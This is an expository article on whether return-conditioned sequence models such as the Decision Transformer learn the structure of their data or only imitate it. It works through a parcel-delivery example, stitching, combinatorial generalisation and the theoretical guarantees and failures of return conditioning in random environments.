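# Does a return-conditioned sequence model learn the structure of its data or only imitate the behaviour in it?

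## What is a return-conditioned sequence model?

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that learns to act from recordings of earlier behaviour. During training it receives a recorded situation and the total reward that followed, and it learns to predict the action that came next. After training, a user replaces the recorded total with a high number, and the network outputs the actions it learned to associate with that number. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Decision Transformer* (2021). *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reports that the 2021 paper had more than 2,000 citations by June 2025.

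The training is ordinary supervised learning, which fits a network to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. It does not search for good decisions, so it is not obvious how the model could make better decisions than the recorded ones, or whether it ever does.

### Three recorded deliveries

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. One example is a robot that carries parcels to a desk in an office building. Its state is its location, and each move to a neighbouring location is an action. The reward for each move is minus the energy used, plus 10 if the robot reaches the desk, where the episode ends. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go at any step is the sum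 of the rewards from that step to the end. In this example, the building's log holds three trajectories.

| Trajectory | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock | go to hall | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | hall | go to store | −4 | 5 |
| 1 | store | go to desk | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | garage | go to hall | −3 | 5 |
| 2 | hall | go to desk | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | dock | go to lift | −3 | 6 |
| 3 | lift | go to desk | 9 | 9 |

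The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. It can be a mixture, such as two controllers and a person with a joystick, and whoever learns from the log usually does not know what the policy was. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed log with no further interaction, so the robot cannot try a new route to see what happens. This suits fields where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare, education and robotics among the fields that could benefit.

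Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use the log. It trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores the rewards. At the dock, the log has one move to the hall and one to the lift, so the network goes each way half the time. Percentile cloning first keeps only the trajectories with the highest returns. If it keeps only trajectory 3, the network always takes the lift and gets a return of 6. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this kind of filtering as a simple method related to conditioning on a return.

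A better route from the dock goes to the hall, for a reward of −1, and then straight to the desk, for a reward of 8. Its return is 7, but the first move occurs only in trajectory 1 and the second only in trajectory 2. Behaviour cloning takes this route by chance one time in four, and percentile cloning never takes it. Dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, finds the route by working backwards. The hall has a value of 8, because the direct move gives 8 and the detour through the store gives only −4 + 9 = 5. The dock then has a value of 7, because going through the hall gives −1 + 8 = 7 and going through the lift gives −3 + 9 = 6. Researchers call combining parts of different trajectories in this way "stitching".

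Q-learning, a standard algorithm, applies the same backward step to estimates. It moves its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the highest estimate at the next state. Because each estimate depends on other estimates, errors can compound in large networks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) notes that value estimates can diverge even when the data come from an expert. An offline learner cannot discover that it has overrated an action, because it cannot try that action. This is why a method that only predicts recorded actions is appealing.

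### From upside-down reinforcement learning to RvS

A reward scores an action without identifying the right one, which makes it hard to use in supervised learning. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes Barto and Dietterich (2004) on fully converting a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised learning problem: "In general, there is no way to do this."

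Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed that the agent take reward as an input instead of predicting it. The input is a command of the form "get this much reward within this much time". Every stretch of past experience, however poor, is then a correct example of how to obey the command to get the reward it got in the time it took. A run of 1,000 steps contains roughly half a million pairs of start and end points, and each pair gives an example.

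Srivastava and colleagues built the first working version. They illustrate it with a toy world of four states and three possible trajectories, small enough for a table to list which action to take for each state, desired return and number of steps. From the first state, the table gives one action for collecting a reward of 1 in one step and another for collecting it in two. In a larger world most entries of such a table would be empty, so they use a network instead, in the hope that it will fill the gaps sensibly. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and observed the speeds should infer that a higher speed takes a harder hit. Their agent learned online rather than offline. It kept acting, stored its best episodes, and drew its next desired returns from between the mean return of those episodes and one standard deviation above it.

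In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) proposed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They treated a mediocre trajectory as perfect supervision for a policy conditioned on a mediocre return. They used a small feed-forward network and multiplied a representation of the target return into each layer so that the network could not learn to ignore it. They reported that their method still performed well below the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

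Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed datasets in 2021 and replaced the small network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Half a year later, *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, dropped the transformer. Its network has two layers and receives the present state and a desired outcome together, with no access to earlier steps. Training maximises the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ, ω), the log-probability of each recorded action aₜ given the state sₜ and an outcome ω that actually followed. The outcome is either the average reward over the remaining steps or a goal, such as a location in a maze. The goal version requires the user to know how the reward is defined, while the average-reward version needs only the rewards themselves.

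RvS performed competitively with the Decision Transformer across a wide range of tasks, but only with careful tuning of the network's size and regularisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that conditioning on return, not the transformer, is probably what makes the method work. Most arguments about whether one model learns structure or only imitates behaviour therefore apply to the other, except those that depend on the transformer's use of history.

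### How the Decision Transformer works

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, so Chen and colleagues write a trajectory as R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, where Rₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ the state and aₜ the action. The return-to-go and the state come before the action, so the network can use both to predict it. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on future rewards rather than past ones.

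The network receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. A separate linear layer for each of the three kinds of token turns the raw numbers into a vector of a common size (for images, a convolutional network does this), and the model adds a learned vector that marks the time step. A mask then ensures that the output at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones.

An appendix to the paper's longer version, *Decision Transformer* (2021), gives K as 20 for simulated walking robots, 50 for the video game Pong and 30 for three other Atari games. Removing the history by setting K to 1 cut the Pong score from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player gets 100. Chen and colleagues guess that earlier steps help the network identify which of several behaviour policies produced the actions. If they are right, the context helps partly by making the imitation more exact.

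The network is trained on stretches of K steps drawn from the data. At each state token, it predicts the action that follows. The loss measures the difference between the predicted and recorded actions, using cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones, averaged over the K steps. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Chen and colleagues found no need to make the network predict states or returns as well, so the loss does not directly measure how well it predicts where an action leads. The network may still learn to represent an action's consequences, but only insofar as this helps it predict recorded actions.

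When the trained model acts, the future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a target return along with the starting state. The network outputs an action, the environment produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. The remainder becomes the next return-to-go token, and the process repeats until the episode ends. Choosing the target takes judgement. For most of the walking robots, Chen and colleagues based it on the return of an expert, and for the Atari games they used either about the highest return in the dataset or about five times that.

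Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since pointed out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that most of the return tokens are redundant. Two successive returns-to-go differ by exactly the reward received between them, so the older ones add only past rewards to what the latest one contains. Past rewards don't help in choosing an action, under the usual assumption that observations and actions contain everything relevant about the present state. The paper's variant keeps only observations and actions in the sequence, adds the latest return-to-go just before the output, and scores higher than the original Decision Transformer.

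### One trajectory as training data and as a rollout

Trajectory 1 from the delivery log becomes the sequence 4, dock, *go to hall*, 5, hall, *go to store*, 9, store, *go to desk*. It supplies three training examples. Given 4 and dock, the correct action is *go to hall*. Given those three tokens followed by 5 and hall, it is *go to store*. Given everything up to and including 9 and store, it is *go to desk*. With K = 2, the last example would lose its first three tokens, and the network would have to predict the action without the information that the trip began at the dock.

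Suppose an untrained network gives each of the two moves from the dock a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy on the first example is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Behaviour cloning cannot reduce its average loss at the dock below −ln 0.5, because the same input is paired with the hall in trajectory 1 and with the lift in trajectory 3. The return-to-go is 4 for the hall and 6 for the lift, so adding it as an input allows the loss to fall towards zero.

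The trained network now controls the robot, starting at the dock with a target return of 6. The network outputs *go to lift*. The reward is −3, so the target rises to 6 − (−3) = 9. At the lift the network outputs *go to desk*, the robot earns 9, the target drops to 0 and the episode ends with a return of exactly 6. Changing the initial target to 4 makes the network follow a different policy with the same weights. The robot takes the detour through the store, and the target rises to 5 and then 9 before dropping to 0.

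The robot could achieve a target of 7, but no training example pairs the dock with a 7. The larger of the two targets that do occur at the dock is paired with taking the lift, so a network that extends this pattern will take the lift and finish with 6. If the robot went to the hall instead, the target would become 8, and trajectory 2 contains that pair, 8 and hall, followed by *go to desk*. The log therefore contains everything needed for the best route, but it is split across two trajectories, and the training loss doesn't specify how to join them.

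### The claim and the reply

Much of the evidence on this question comes from D4RL, a collection of tasks by Fu and colleagues. Each task has a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for testing the learned policy. In *Minari* (2026), Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues regenerated these tasks on maintained software, and they still call D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. D4RL's locomotion datasets record simulated robots controlled by policies that range from untrained to expert. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal, and it gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. Fu and colleagues designed the AntMaze tasks to test stitching, and many of the recorded walks lead somewhere other than the goal.

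Chen and colleagues made a strong claim for their model. They wrote in their abstract that it "simply outputs the optimal actions", and in their introduction they wrote of "policy improvement without the need for dynamic programming". The second phrase refers to a small shortest-path experiment. They trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each over a graph of 20 nodes, and it then generated paths nearly as short as possible. Of these paths, 15.8 percent were not part of any recorded walk, so the model did stitch in a minority of cases. But the set-up made this easier, because the model generated its own returns-to-go and a hand-set preference for short paths biased them upwards. Chen and colleagues did not use this bias in their other experiments.

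Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, showed that, with unlimited data, the training objective converges to a re-weighted version of the behaviour policy. An action gains probability to the extent that the target return followed it more often than it followed the state in general. They conclude that such a policy is optimal only under stricter conditions than dynamic programming needs, and that it generally cannot stitch together parts of different trajectories. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, accepts that the method does not recover optimal policies. For tasks that end in success or failure, he proves that exactly imitating the successful trajectories never lowers the success rate, though it hardly raises it if the recorded choice of action made little difference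 to the outcome.

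## What would show that the model has learned more than imitation?

A high score on its own is weak evidence that a model has learned more than imitation. If the log contains good trajectories, a model can score well either by copying them or by learning where each action leads. A useful baseline is a table that lists every recorded pair of state and return-to-go with the action that followed. The table is a pure imitator, since it gives the recorded action for a recorded pair and nothing for any other pair. A return-conditioned model has learned more than imitation to the extent that it succeeds where this table fails.

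### Four abilities to test

The easiest test is to select among recorded behaviours, such as trajectory 1 for a target return of 4 and trajectory 3 for a target of 6. Behaviour cloning cannot do this, but the table does it perfectly. *Decision Transformer* reports that in Pong and on two of the walking robots, the model's returns matched its targets almost exactly. This is good evidence that the model uses its target, but the table would do equally well for any target that occurs in the data.

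The model might also use poor trajectories to get better at good ones. A network can do this because the same weights serve every return, whereas in the table a trip with a return of 4 and a trip with a return of 6 fill in separate entries, and percentile cloning discards the poor trips altogether. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that if the network can represent only a small and well-structured set of policies, low-return trajectories can inform what it does at high returns. One way to test this is to delete the poor trajectories and check whether the model gets worse at high targets. A drop in performance would not be enough to show that the model has learned more than imitation, because poor trajectories can also help it learn to interpret its inputs. For example, a network that plays Pong from images has to learn to find the ball, which it can do just as well from bad games as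 from good ones. Behaviour cloning benefits from this too, without learning which actions lead to which returns.

The best route in the delivery log requires recombining parts of trajectories. The table has no entry for the dock with a target of 7. Behaviour cloning sometimes takes the route by luck, so a test has to compare the model's success rate with that of a policy that ignores the target.

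The table also has no entries for returns and tasks absent from the data, whereas a network always outputs something. Some new targets need only a blend of what the data contain. In the ball-hitting example of Srivastava and colleagues, a smooth curve through the recorded hits gives the right hit for a new speed. But no blend of recorded actions achieves a return of 7 at the dock, so that target tests both recombination and the response to an unseen return.

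### Three meanings of "stitching"

Most of the dispute concerns recombination, and researchers use the word "stitching" for several things. Fu and colleagues meant joining recorded paths end to end, as opposed to generalising outside the dataset. In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) instead treat stitching as a form of generalisation. They also distinguish three properties that the word covers: preferring a rare good path to common worse ones, evaluating policies other than the one that collected the data, and connecting states that never occur in one trajectory.

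The delivery log is too small to contain a rare path, but it is enough to distinguish the other two properties. The table below gives three ways to value the move from the dock to the hall.

| Method | Value of going to the hall | Value of going to the lift | Choice at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the recorded returns-to-go | 4 | 6 | lift |
| Evaluate the recorded behaviour by dynamic programming | −1 + 6.5 = 5.5 | 6 | lift |
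| Assume the best move from the hall | −1 + 8 = 7 | 6 | hall |

Averaging gives 4 because only trajectory 1 makes the move. Dynamic programming gives 5.5 because half of the recorded visits to the hall continue to the store, which is worth 5, and half go straight to the desk, which is worth 8. The estimate rises from 4 to 5.5 because dynamic programming connects the dock to a move that only trajectory 2 contains. Evaluating a different policy, one that always goes straight from the hall to the desk, raises it from 5.5 to 7. Q-learning makes both changes. SARSA, a related method, averages over the recorded actions instead of taking the best one, so it reaches only 5.5 and sends the robot to the lift.

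Whether a method learns to prefer a rare good path depends partly on how much data it needs. Suppose the log grew to 1,000 trips from the dock, and five of them took the best route. A return-conditioned model would have five examples of a return of 7 at the dock, while dynamic programming could also learn from every trip that made just one of the two moves. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, analyse this advantage for methods related to Q-learning. In their example, a shop tries out 100 designs of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. The shop could value each design by counting sales among the customers who saw it, but there may be very few sales to count. Alternatively, it could multiply the design's click rate by the sales rate at the checkout, which it can estimate from the customers of all 100 designs. In one of their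 simulations, with episodes of 120 steps, this kind of pooling cut the mean squared error about fivefold. However, the pooled estimate is biased if some designs attract customers who are less likely to buy once they reach the checkout.

More data make up for the lack of pooling, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic case in which the number of trajectories a return-conditioned model needs grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

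It is less clear how more data affects the evaluation of other policies, and Ghugare and colleagues make no claim about it. Russo proves that imitating successful trajectories amounts to exactly one cautious step of improvement on the behaviour policy. In one example, two levers succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the behaviour policy pulls them equally often. The better lever accounts for 50.5 percent of the successful pulls, so even with unlimited data, a model that imitates those pulls perfectly will choose it only 50.5 percent of the time. This raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, while always pulling the better lever would raise it to 50.5 percent.

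Not every method in this family is certain to achieve even one step of policy improvement. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that labelling experience with the outcome it reached and then imitating it does not necessarily improve the policy. A method can also score well without repeated improvement. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) reports that one step, based on the values of the recorded behaviour, often beats algorithms that take many steps. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a method can improve its policy repeatedly.

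Connecting states that never share a trajectory is a different problem from the one in the lever example. There, the log contains plenty of pulls of the better lever, and the method underuses them. If no recorded policy ever visits two states in one trajectory, the log will contain no example that connects them, however long those policies run.

### Combinatorial generalisation as a gap

Ghugare and colleagues define this last property for models that receive a goal instead of a return. Given a state s and a goal state g, the model should get from s to g. They use the term "combinatorial generalisation" for success on pairs where both states occur in the data, but never together.

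The definition starts from how the data are generated. Each trajectory has a context h that the log does not record, such as a destination or the person at the controls, and a single policy βₕ acts throughout. Each training example takes a state from a trajectory and uses a later state from the same trajectory as its goal.

Behaviour cloning on the pooled log learns a single policy, β(a | s) = Σₕ βₕ(a | s) p(h | s). At each state, it mixes the recorded policies in proportion to their shares of the visits to that state. In effect, β draws a new context at every step, whereas each recorded trajectory keeps one context throughout. By a classic theorem, β visits every state as often as the recorded mixture does. However, Lemma 4.1 of the paper by Ghugare and colleagues shows that β need not produce the same pairs of states and later states. According to them, earlier analyses of these methods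 had not made this distinction.

The definition compares the trained model's performance f(s, g), for example its success rate, on the two kinds of pair:

gap = E[f(s, g)] for pairs from β − E[f(s, g)] for pairs from the individual βₕ

The first term is test performance and the second is training performance. By this measure, a model generalises combinatorially if the two are close, and a large negative gap means it fails on combinations. But the gap can also be small when a model fails. A model that never reaches any goal has no gap, and β also produces many pairs that do occur in training, which dilute the failures. In their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues therefore test only pairs that never occur together in training.

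In supervised learning, a model ordinarily generalises to new samples from the same distribution as its training data. An image classifier trained on one set of holiday photographs, for example, classifies another set. As the training set grows, performance on the training set becomes a reliable estimate of performance on new samples, and statistical theory gives the rate. That theory does not cover a test whose examples come from a different distribution.

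### The five-state example

The proof of Lemma 4.1 uses a world with five states and two actions, up and right. One policy starts at state 2 and moves up through state 3 to state 5. Another starts at state 1 and moves right through state 3 to state 4. An agent that enters state 4 or 5 stays there. Each policy supplies half of the trajectories, so the pooled data contains "up" and "right" equally often at state 3. A policy cloned from this data therefore chooses each action half the time at that state.

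| Start | End in the recorded trajectories | End under the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | always state 4 | state 4 or state 5, half the time each |
| State 2 | always state 5 | state 4 or state 5, half the time each |

In both columns, half of all trajectories end at state 4 and half at state 5, as the theorem requires. The columns differ only in which starts are paired with which ends.

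The pair (2, 4) makes the difference exact. The definition weights a state t steps into the future by (1 − γ)γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In training, the pair has probability zero, because the policy that visits state 2 never visits state 4, and the policy that visits state 4 never visits state 2. The cloned policy starts at state 2 half the time, which gives that state a weight of (1 − γ)/2. From there, it is at state 4 with probability one half from the second step onwards, so the weight of state 4 is (1 − γ)(γ²/2 + γ³/2 + …) = γ²/2. The product is γ²(1 − γ)/4, or about 0.02 for γ = 0.9. (The last line of the published proof has (1 − γ)²/4, an algebraic slip that leaves the conclusion intact, since both expressions are above zero.)

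### Why infinite data do not help

Another million trajectories from these two policies would only repeat the same two paths. The training loss is an average over the pairs in the data, which don't include state 2 with goal 4, so the network's output for that pair never affects the loss. Two networks can both reach the lowest possible loss even if, for that pair, one outputs "up" and the other outputs "right", a move that no recorded trajectory makes from state 2. It would help to have data in which the policy that starts at state 2 sometimes turned right at state 3. The pair would then occur, and connecting the two states would only require finding a rare path.

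The log contains the information needed, since it shows that state 2 leads to state 3 and that state 3 can lead to state 4. Combining these facts requires the assumption that what happens after state 3 does not depend on how the agent got there. Q-learning builds this assumption into its backward step. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) points out that behaviour cloning does not make this assumption, and the same is true when the network receives a goal.

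An experiment by Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (October 2026) supports the diagnosis. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, they trained goal-conditioned cloning on short walks through mazes and tested it on long ones, where it succeeded 31 percent of the time. Replacing half of the training goals with synthetic ones modelled on the later states of single trajectories raised the success rate only to 37 percent, while using synthetic goals modelled on the later states of the pooled policy β raised it to 79 percent.

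Still, Lemma 4.1 removes a guarantee and does not prove that every network will fail. A network has to produce some output for the pair (2, 4), and that output may be correct. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that larger networks narrowed the gap even for agents that learned values from complete trajectories, without any backward step between states. Those agents chose actions by their estimated values and collected their own data, so the result does not carry over directly to return-conditioned models.

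### When success or failure misleads

A network can get from state 2 to state 4 without having joined the two paths. Every recorded action at state 2 is "up", so a network that learned to go up there whatever the goal will reach state 3, where the data contain the right move for goal 4. A network that learned to go right whenever the goal is 4, whatever the state, fits the data equally well but fails. Ghugare and colleagues observed both shortcuts in a similar small world, where three of ten trained Decision Transformers succeeded. When they changed the data so that the right action at the start depended on the goal, none succeeded. A convincing test needs a start like that, such as the dock in the delivery log, where the return-to-go decides between two moves.

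Failure can also mislead, because outside small worlds two trajectories seldom pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path hardly ever does. They call stitching "exact" when the recorded paths share a state, as they do at state 3, and "generalised" when they do not and the network must also connect states that differ.

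They also distinguish between open and closed tests. In one of their tasks, an agent learns to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid and must then carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. This test is open because the agent can drop a box too early, creating an arrangement that never occurred in training, and may then fail because the arrangement is unfamiliar. In a closed test, the agent can solve the task without leaving familiar states. They built one by starting some boxes on their targets during training but none in the test, so only the pairing of state and goal is new.

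## What does the training objective guarantee?

A trained network can fail because it is too small or because its log is too short. Brandfonbrener and colleagues rule out both causes by analysing a perfect learner, which has unlimited data and can represent any policy. This learner's behaviour depends only on the training objective and the behaviour policy, so a bigger network or a longer log cannot fix its failures.

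### Re-weighted imitation

The loss is the average of −log π(a | s, R), where R is the return-to-go that followed the recorded action a in state s. Take all the recorded visits to one state that led to one particular return-to-go. If 70 percent of them began with a left turn, the loss on those visits is lowest when the network gives the left turn a probability of 0.7. The perfect learner therefore outputs P(a | s, R), the share of each action among the visits to s that led to R. Bayes' rule rewrites this share as

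π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The first factor is the behaviour policy's probability for the action. P(R | s, a) is the probability that the return R follows if the behaviour policy takes action a and then continues as usual, and P(R | s) is that probability averaged over all the policy's actions. At the dock in the delivery log, the behaviour policy takes the lift half the time. Every trip by lift had a return of 6, but only half of all trips did, so conditioning on a return of 6 doubles the lift's probability from 1/2 to 1.

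This is still imitation, because an action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero for every target. But the ratio does contain information about the consequences of actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that P(R | s, a) is central to distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of future returns instead of their average. To reach the lowest loss, a network has to capture how this spread differs between actions. However, the spread assumes that the behaviour policy makes all the later decisions, so an action that usually came before a mistake looks bad even if a better policy would avoid the mistake.

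### When the result is optimal

The main guarantee is Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. It covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it has three conditions:

1. Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with a probability of at least α.
2. Near-deterministic dynamics: every action in every state has one normal reward and one normal next state, and anything else happens with a probability of at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
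3. Consistent targets: after each step, the target drops by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

Under these conditions, the perfect learner's average return J satisfies

average target − J ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

With 10 steps, a surprise rate ε of 0.001 and coverage α of 0.1, the model falls short of its target by at most 1.2, where the maximum return is 10. With 100 steps and the same ε and α, the bound is 120, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 100.

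A second bound compares the model with the best possible policy. If the user asks for the return that the best policy would get if nothing random happened, the model's return is within ε(1/α + 3)H² of that policy's. The model is optimal if the environment is fully deterministic, the target equals the best achievable return from each starting state, and the behaviour policy sometimes achieves that return.

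The proof uses the fact that, in a deterministic environment, the chance of getting the target return after an action equals the chance of getting the remaining return from the next state. When the re-weighting formula is multiplied along a whole sequence of actions, each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator. This leaves the behaviour policy's probability for the sequence, divided by the probability of the target return. Sequences with any other return get a probability of zero. The perfect learner thus replays the behaviour policy's own trajectories with the target return, in their original proportions, and cannot do better than the best of them. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) traces this ceiling to the third condition.

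In the delivery log, no trip from the dock achieves the best return of 7. If the behaviour policy chose at random at the hall, wherever the robot came from, a quarter of the trips from the dock in a longer log would return 7. A perfect learner given that target would then take the best route every time. But if a controller that always makes the detour runs every trip from the dock that passes through the hall, the coverage of 7 is zero and the theorem does not apply.

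### Luck and skill

The bound divides ε by α, so even slight randomness does a lot of harm when the target return is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with two bandits, or single-decision problems. The table shows what a perfect learner does when ε is 0.1 and the target return is 1.

| Problem | Action | Reward | Share in the data | Share with a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
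| First | safe | always 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First | gamble | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | good | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | poor | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the first problem, only the gamble can return exactly 1, so the model always gambles. Its average return is 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the data and 0.9 for the safe action. Its chance of a return of exactly 1 is 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the data, so it has improved by its own objective. The training objective favours actions that make the target return more likely, and here those actions lower the average return.

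A target of 0.9 would solve the first problem, but no target solves the second, where the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The good action produced a return of 1 in 9 percent of all episodes (0.1 × 0.9), and so did the poor action (0.9 × 0.1). Given a target of 1, the model therefore chooses each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5. This is well above the data's average of 0.18, but always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Given a target of 0, the model almost always chooses the poor action.

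Making the environment more predictable does not necessarily help. With ε at 0.001, the gamble in the first problem returns 1 once in a thousand times and the safe action returns 0.999, yet a model given a target of 1 still gambles. This is because the target return has become rarer in proportion to ε, so ε/α is still 2.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such a model imitates lucky decisions as if they were good ones. In their example, a player can take a sure reward of 1 or one of two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the recorded player chose at random, a model that fits the data perfectly takes this gamble a third of the time when given a target return of 1, and averages (1 + 1 − 2.5)/3, or about −0.17. Selecting the trajectories that returned 1 removes every episode in which the gamble lost,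 so the gamble appears always to win. No policy could produce that distribution of trajectories in the actual environment.

They also prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a perfect learner that sees the whole history to achieve its target every time. Knowing that a trajectory achieved the target must not change the probability of any state transition in it, given what came before. A return usually violates this condition in a random environment, because a high return is evidence that the transitions were lucky.

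### Replies to the luck argument

One solution is to condition on an average return that luck does not distort. ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, uses one network to sort trajectories into clusters and another to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. Training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions but do not help the second network predict the next state. The clusters then reflect what the agent did, not its luck. ESPER labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return and trains the policy on these labels in the usual way. In the gambling example, each action could form its own cluster, and the bad gamble would be labelled −2.5 even in episodes where the agent won.

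Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where reaching a tile of 128 earns a reward of 1. A Decision Transformer scored 0.57 at its best target, conservative Q-learning (an offline method that estimates values) scored 0.70, and ESPER scored 0.81. Increasing the data from 5 percent to all five million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer, as expected if the fault lies in the objective. In Connect Four, against an opponent with a random weakness, ESPER scored 0.99 and conservative Q-learning 0.61. The paper gives the Decision Transformer's Connect Four score as 0.8 in one place and as no more than 0.2 in another. ESPER depends on a network that can predict transitions reasonably well, so its advantage comes from modelling how the environment responds, which the original loss does not require.

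Russo attributes the fault to the definition of success. If returns lie between 0 and 1, one can label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return and imitate only the successes. The success rate then equals the average return, so the proof that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate also applies to the average return. In the first bandit, the safe action would supply 90 percent of the successes, and the resulting policy would earn 0.82 instead of 0.1. Nothing would change in the second bandit, because every return is already 0 or 1.

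A stricter definition of success can still work better, up to a point. In another of Russo's examples, 99 levers have an average reward of 0.5, with individual rewards that tend towards the extremes, and one lever reliably gives about 0.9. Counting only fairly high rewards as successes favours the reliable lever much more strongly than the random labels do. But if the threshold is too high, the successes come from the most volatile levers, and the new policy does worse than the data. A user who asks a return-conditioned model for a very high return takes a similar risk.

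### How much randomness is too much?

The first bandit is a difficult case, and many environments are much easier. Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks (simulated robots and Atari games) are deterministic or nearly so. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that Schmidhuber designed the original method for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in others. They study models that alternate between collecting data and training, and they treat the Decision Transformer as a single round of this process.

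For finite environments and unlimited data, Štrupl and colleagues prove that behaviour stays near-optimal if the environment is close enough to a deterministic one. They also give an example in which the environment is already random and a tiny change in the transition probabilities makes performance change abruptly. The failure in the first bandit doesn't contradict their proof, because in the nearest deterministic version of that problem the gamble always pays 0, so a return of 1 is impossible. If the behaviour policy can also achieve the target in the deterministic version, coverage does not vanish as ε shrinks, and the bound in Theorem 1 goes to zero.

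Theorem 1 is hard to apply to continuous rewards, because even a tiny deviation from the normal reward counts as a surprise. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) allow deviations within a small tolerance and let the user set two targets, one for the return and one for a safety cost, such as the number of times a robot enters a forbidden area. Under further assumptions about the network and the data, they prove that the achieved values equal the targets plus a small bias and a random error. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends Theorem 1 to the same setting. Its coverage condition applies to the return and the cost jointly, which is more demanding than covering each separately.

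In practice the mismatch can be large. Wachi and colleagues tested a Decision Transformer with both targets on nine simulated robot tasks, setting its cost target to the permitted limit. Its average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks and was more than twice the limit on one of them. After they adjusted both targets by cautious trial and error in the simulator, the model stayed within the limit on all nine. The trained model could therefore behave safely, but the obvious targets did not always produce that behaviour. Finding targets that did required new interaction with the environment, which a purely offline method does not have.

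### Repeated rounds

In the second bandit, one round of training raises the average return from 0.18 to 0.5. A model that can collect fresh data could train for more rounds. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under broad conditions, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by the average return that follows it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the second bandit, the good action's average return is nine times the poor one's, so each round multiplies the good action's odds by nine. Its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then to 0.9 and 0.988, and the average return reaches 0.89 after three rounds.

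Progress can also be very slow. With the two levers that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, the odds of choosing the better one grow by only 2 percent per round, and it takes 230 rounds for the probability of choosing it to reach 99 percent. Brun and Sun show that for single decisions the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. For longer problems in which later rewards count for less, their bound is a power of the precision, with an exponent that depends on the problem.

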